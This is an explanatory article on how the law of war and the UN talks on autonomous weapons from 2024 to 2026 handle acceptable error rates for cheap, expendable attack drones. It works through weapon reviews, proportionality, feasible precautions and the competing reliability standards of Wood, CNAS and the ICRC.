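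The most relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but accepts many of its rules as binding custom and reviews its weapons under its own policy. Membership in the protocol is a poor guide to how well a state reviews its weapons. At UN talks in September 2026, Ukraine's delegation said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some members have none, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

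### Legal duties without an error rate

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Reviewers do not have to show that the weapon never makes mistakes. They can approve a drone for use against warships at sea and rule out its use in cities. But they can hardly make such decisions about a drone that picks its own targets unless someone has measured how often it picks the wrong ones.

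The protocol also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ban would clearly cover a drone that chose at random among the vehicles on a busy road, but probably not one that chose correctly 999 times in 1,000. The protocol does not set the error rate at which the ban begins to apply.

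Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The advantage has to come from the attack, so money saved by buying a cheaper drone does not count. The rule allows some chance of error. If a drone hurts a bystander in one of every 50 attacks on tanks at the edge of a village, a commander could reasonably decide that destroying a tank justifies that risk. Over 500 such attacks, the army should expect to hurt ten people. But commanders normally weigh each attack separately, so nobody has to decide whether the total harm is excessive.

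A mistaken attack is not necessarily illegal, because the law judges commanders by the information they reasonably had at the time. A crew that checks carefully and still hits a grocer's truck may have broken no rule. Its decision would be much harder to defend if it knew that its software confused grocers' trucks with army trucks and launched over a market road anyway.

### What a low price does to "feasible"

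Cost can affect what the law requires of attackers, because some of their duties extend only to what is "feasible". People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions, in their choice of weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. A separate treaty on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

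The supply of weapons is plausibly one of those military considerations. A crew that has only basic drones cannot use better ones, and a commander with ten accurate missiles left may save them for targets that nothing else can destroy. A poorly equipped army may therefore be allowed to make some attacks that a better-equipped one would have to make with a more accurate weapon.

A weapon's low price makes precautions more affordable. Suppose a drone's software breaks off the attack whenever it is unsure of the target, and a stricter setting cuts the hit rate from 50 percent to 40 percent and the rate of mistaken attacks from 1 percent to 0.1 percent (invented figures). The army then needs 250 launches instead of 200 to get 100 hits, and it should expect 0.25 mistaken attacks instead of two. With $1,000 drones, the 50 extra launches cost $50,000, or about $29,000 for each mistaken attack avoided.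 With $1 million missiles, they cost $50 million, or about $29 million for each mistaken attack avoided.

An army could plausibly call the stricter setting impracticable for the missiles. It would have a much weaker case for the drones, unless it was also short of crews. Expendability is therefore a reason to demand fewer mistakes, because the owner can afford to discard a drone whenever the target is in doubt. The same applies when a pilot notices a civilian at the last moment. The protocol requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and the pilot can comply by steering the drone into a field, at a cost of only $1,000.

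However, the duty to take precautions falls on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and they have to work with whatever somebody else bought. If a procurement office leaves out a better camera to save $100, the crew cannot take the precautions that the camera would have allowed. Article 36 does not solve this problem, because reviewers have to ask whether the drone is legal, not whether the state could have afforded a safer one. An office could therefore lower the standard for a whole fleet to save money, and none of the crews would be breaking the law by using what they had.

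### Wood's case for judging the user with the weapon

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks a general reliability score for a weapon is of little use. Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* answers critics who say autonomous weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians reliably enough to be used. Wood agrees that the law demands basic reliability and adequate testing, and that it is difficult to see how anyone could direct a sufficiently unreliable weapon at a specific military objective.

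Wood's first premise is that reliability depends on conditions. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a swamp and more often in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a reliable weapon unreliable within an hour.

The next premise is that people can rely on a weapon only if they can predict what it will do, and some people predict better than others. A dog's owner can often predict what the dog will do when a stranger cannot, and an engineer can tell how a complicated machine will behave when a layperson could only guess.

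A weapon's reliability depends partly on its user. A trained marine who keeps clearing sand from a rifle may get better results in the desert than a novice would under ideal conditions. Autonomous weapons depend on even more people, including those who maintain and load them, fix their software and respond to jamming.

Wood also argues that a weapon can work exactly as designed and still hit the wrong target. An anti-radiation missile generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. Wood blames whoever fires it where both are operating, because the missile did what anyone familiar with it would have predicted.

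Wood concludes that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a particular task and a particular user. On this view, an imperfect weapon is permissible if its users are competent enough to know its limits and allow for them. They don't necessarily have to supervise it during the attack. Wood's example is a fully autonomous weapon that clears an enemy trench system, operating for a short period within a narrow area where everything is military.

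The premise about conditions is hard to dispute, but the premise about prediction is weaker for drones that recognize images. The user of an anti-radiation missile can state its targeting rule in a sentence and check the area for civilian transmitters. Nobody can state how a neural network tells trucks from tractors, so even its developers cannot predict on which roads it will fail. Wood replies that soldiers and combat dogs are opaque too, and that both can be highly reliable.

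But a handler works with the same dog for years, whereas a crew flies each one-way drone once. The crew can apply what it learns from one drone to the next only while the software stays the same, and nightly retraining would keep making that knowledge obsolete. Training can also be as short as the two hours per model in the first Gauntlet. Wood's conclusion can still be right, but an army that relies on it has to measure its drones' weaknesses and teach every crew about them, which reduces the savings from using cheap drones. Wood permits imperfect weapons because of how people use them and never appeals to their price, so the argument does not excuse a weapon for being cheap.

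Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, also accepts some imperfection, but for different reasons. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he challenges the claim that machines will never be able to comply with the law of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. In a reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he adds that his case does not depend on machines reaching a fixed degree of legal compliance. If machines are judged against people doing the same job, the acceptable rate of mistaken attacks would fall whenever human crews improved. Wood objects to comparing machines directly with people, and would compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. No army has published the rate of mistaken attacks needed for either comparison.

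### One drone over a trench line and over a town

CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) sets a stricter standard, though not a numerical one, for autonomous weapons that hunt and attack targets where people cannot oversee or control them in real time. It says these weapons must be "extremely reliable", because civilians, friendly troops and enemy forces may all be in the same area and the enemy will be trying to deceive the software.

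The CNAS report opens with a hypothetical case set in 2035. A commander sends two attack drones from different manufacturers at what looks like an enemy tank. One drone classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming prevents anyone from resolving the disagreement, and the batteries are running low. Because each drone might have passed its own tests, CNAS argues that reliability must be a property of all the systems operating together, and it wants standards for how they should behave toward one another.

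Wood and CNAS disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because CNAS's standard also depends on where and how people use the weapon. They differ over how much carefully choosing the time and place can make up for the lack of supervision during the attack.

Suppose a drone searches for enemy vehicles by itself, out of radio contact, and mistakes 2 percent of the civilian vehicles it encounters for targets. It encounters a civilian vehicle on only one flight in 1,000 over a trench line that civilians have left, but passes 40 on each flight over a town. Suppose also that its mistakes are independent and that it does not find a real target first.

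| Where the drone searches (invented figures) | Chance of a mistaken attack per flight |
|---|---|
| Trench line | 1 in 50,000 |
| Trench line, but one flight in 100 strays over the town | About 1 in 180 |
| Town | About 55 percent |

Wood is right about the drone over the trench line. Its recognition software is poor, but the commander has chosen a place where that hardly matters. The same drone is clearly unacceptable over the town. To make it as safe there as it is over the trenches, engineers would have to cut its error rate from 2 percent to about one in 2 million per vehicle. Testers would then need about 4.6 million encounters without a mistake to support that figure at 90 percent confidence, so CNAS's standard could easily rule out flights over the town.

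Stray flights are a difficulty for Wood's example, because a commander who relies on the choice of place needs the drone to stay there. In this case, even one stray flight in 28,000 would double the rate of mistaken attacks. Even over the trenches, therefore, the system that keeps the drone inside its area has to be extremely reliable, although the system that recognizes trucks does not. Spoofed satellite signals could defeat the system that keeps the drone inside its area.

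Better recognition would also not prevent every mistake in the town. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A drone could identify the bus perfectly and still attack it after it had regained protection. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

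If the drone targets people as well as vehicles, the trench line is no longer an easy case either, because it may contain soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the law protects them. If they make up one in 20 of the soldiers a drone finds, and the software cannot recognize either condition, one in 20 of its attacks on people will be on someone the law protects. Wood answers that gunners who shell a trench make no fresh judgments between shells, so a drone arguably needs none either. But the drone has a camera and singles out a person, whereas gunners fire at a position, often without seeing who is in it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants such attacks banned.

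### Whether planned losses make commanders careless

Wood's argument and the legal duties both depend on people taking care over when and where they attack. In Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026), James Giordano and John Bitterman warn that expendable weapons may weaken this care. They argue that operators, commanders and politicians "may become relatively desensitized" to losing machines when plans already assume those losses. Armed forces could then rely on quantity at the expense of discrimination. Leaders might also use force more readily if the weapons seem disposable and no crew is at risk.

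The essay presents this as a possibility and offers no data on how commanders behave. Its warning applies to mistaken attacks only if commanders who are untroubled by losing a drone also worry less about whom it might hit. The designers of an expendable weapon intend commanders to accept its loss, and a commander can do so while still worrying about hitting the wrong people.

Some evidence suggests that commanders are careless with cheap weapons. Jajcay's commanders in Ukraine, for example, ordered flights into almost certain jamming. His figures cannot show whether they were also careless about bystanders. Better evidence would come from units that use both cheap and expensive weapons. If a unit called off fewer attacks with the cheap ones, against similar targets and with civilians equally close, that would support the claim that cheap weapons make commanders less careful about bystanders.

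Cheap weapons could also make attacks less careful even if nobody's attitude changed, because a staff that reviews hundreds of drone flights a day has much less time for each than one that reviews a few missile strikes. Adding reviewers or reducing the number of unsupervised attacks would help with this, while reminding commanders to care would do little.

The opposing claim is that unmanned weapons make restraint easier. Soldiers at a checkpoint who see a car speeding toward them may have to fire before they know whether the driver is a bomber or a frightened civilian, because waiting could kill them. A machine has no life to protect, so its operator or its software can wait. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made a version of this argument. It is stronger when the weapon is cheap, because if waiting is a mistake, the army loses a $1,000 drone.

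Restraint may be possible, but people still have to want it. FPV pilots in Ukraine are some distance from their targets and can see them on video, yet the Institute for the Study of War considers much of the harm from their drones intentional. Crews using one-way drones also face some pressure to attack. A reusable drone that finds no clear target can come home, but a one-way drone with a dying battery is usually lost whether or not it hits anything, so a crew may prefer a doubtful target to none. An army can counter this pressure by ordering crews to break off when in doubt and by not counting abandoned attacks against them.

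### What states have proposed at the UN

Diplomats have spent years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. A group of governmental experts worked on possible rules from 2024 to 2026. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The draft sets no acceptable error rate and makes no exception for cheap weapons.

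Many of the draft's practical measures would limit damage from an imperfect weapon. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, and ensure that it can be deactivated in time or neutralize itself. They should test it, including with realistic simulations, and review any change that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or attacks targets. An army that retrained its drones every night would have to decide each time whether the change was significant enough to require a review.

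The draft's wording on reliability changed repeatedly. The advocacy group Article 36 (2025) counted predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability among the core elements in an earlier version. None of these words appears in the December text. They were back by July 2026, and the ICRC urged states to keep a requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". It linked this requirement to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons.

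At the final session, which began on August 31, delegates argued over whether to restore the word "adequately". Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted either that word or "sufficiently" in the text, according to the United Nations transcript. Australia argued that a weapon has to be predictable enough to inform human judgment and keep its effects within the law. The text could seem to require perfection without a qualifier, but including one leaves each state to decide how much is enough. Singapore mentioned that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard the text required. Nobody in that exchange proposed a number or asked for a lower standard for cheap weapons. Ukraine, which depends heavily on cheap drones, supported keeping both predictability and reliability and called the provision common sense.

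Britain objected that predictability has no distinct legal meaning. A delegation from Utrecht University agreed that it is not a separate legal rule, but argued that the rules on precautions and proportionality depend on it, because attackers cannot weigh effects they cannot foresee. The delegation also suggested that states keep operational logs.

Testing caused similar disagreements. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain thought simulations might be unnecessary if other methods could establish how a weapon would perform. Utrecht's delegation warned that deleting "variable" from the description of test environments would let states test in too narrow a range of conditions. In the trench example, a state could then test a drone only over trenches, without learning about the flights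 that stray over the town.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that this could cover a changing network in which a sensor finds the target, a program confirms it and a separate weapon attacks. States might then have to review components that are not weapons, and Sari doubts it is clear whether they intended this. The broad description is useful for assessing reliability, because a cheap drone's mistakes may start with a bad report from a scout drone that nobody tested with it.

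The report is not binding. Turkey was ready to accept it on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

At a review conference in Geneva in November, states considered a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. A clear majority initially backed it, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account by a supporter of a treaty. Russia and the United States worked to weaken the text. At about two in the morning on November 21, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".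 Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it will be binding. They can now start drafting rules, drawing on the experts' work on testing and predictability. But because they have to decide by consensus, a single government can block a reliability requirement. For now, each state's weapons reviewers and commanders have to decide for themselves how many mistaken attacks are too many.
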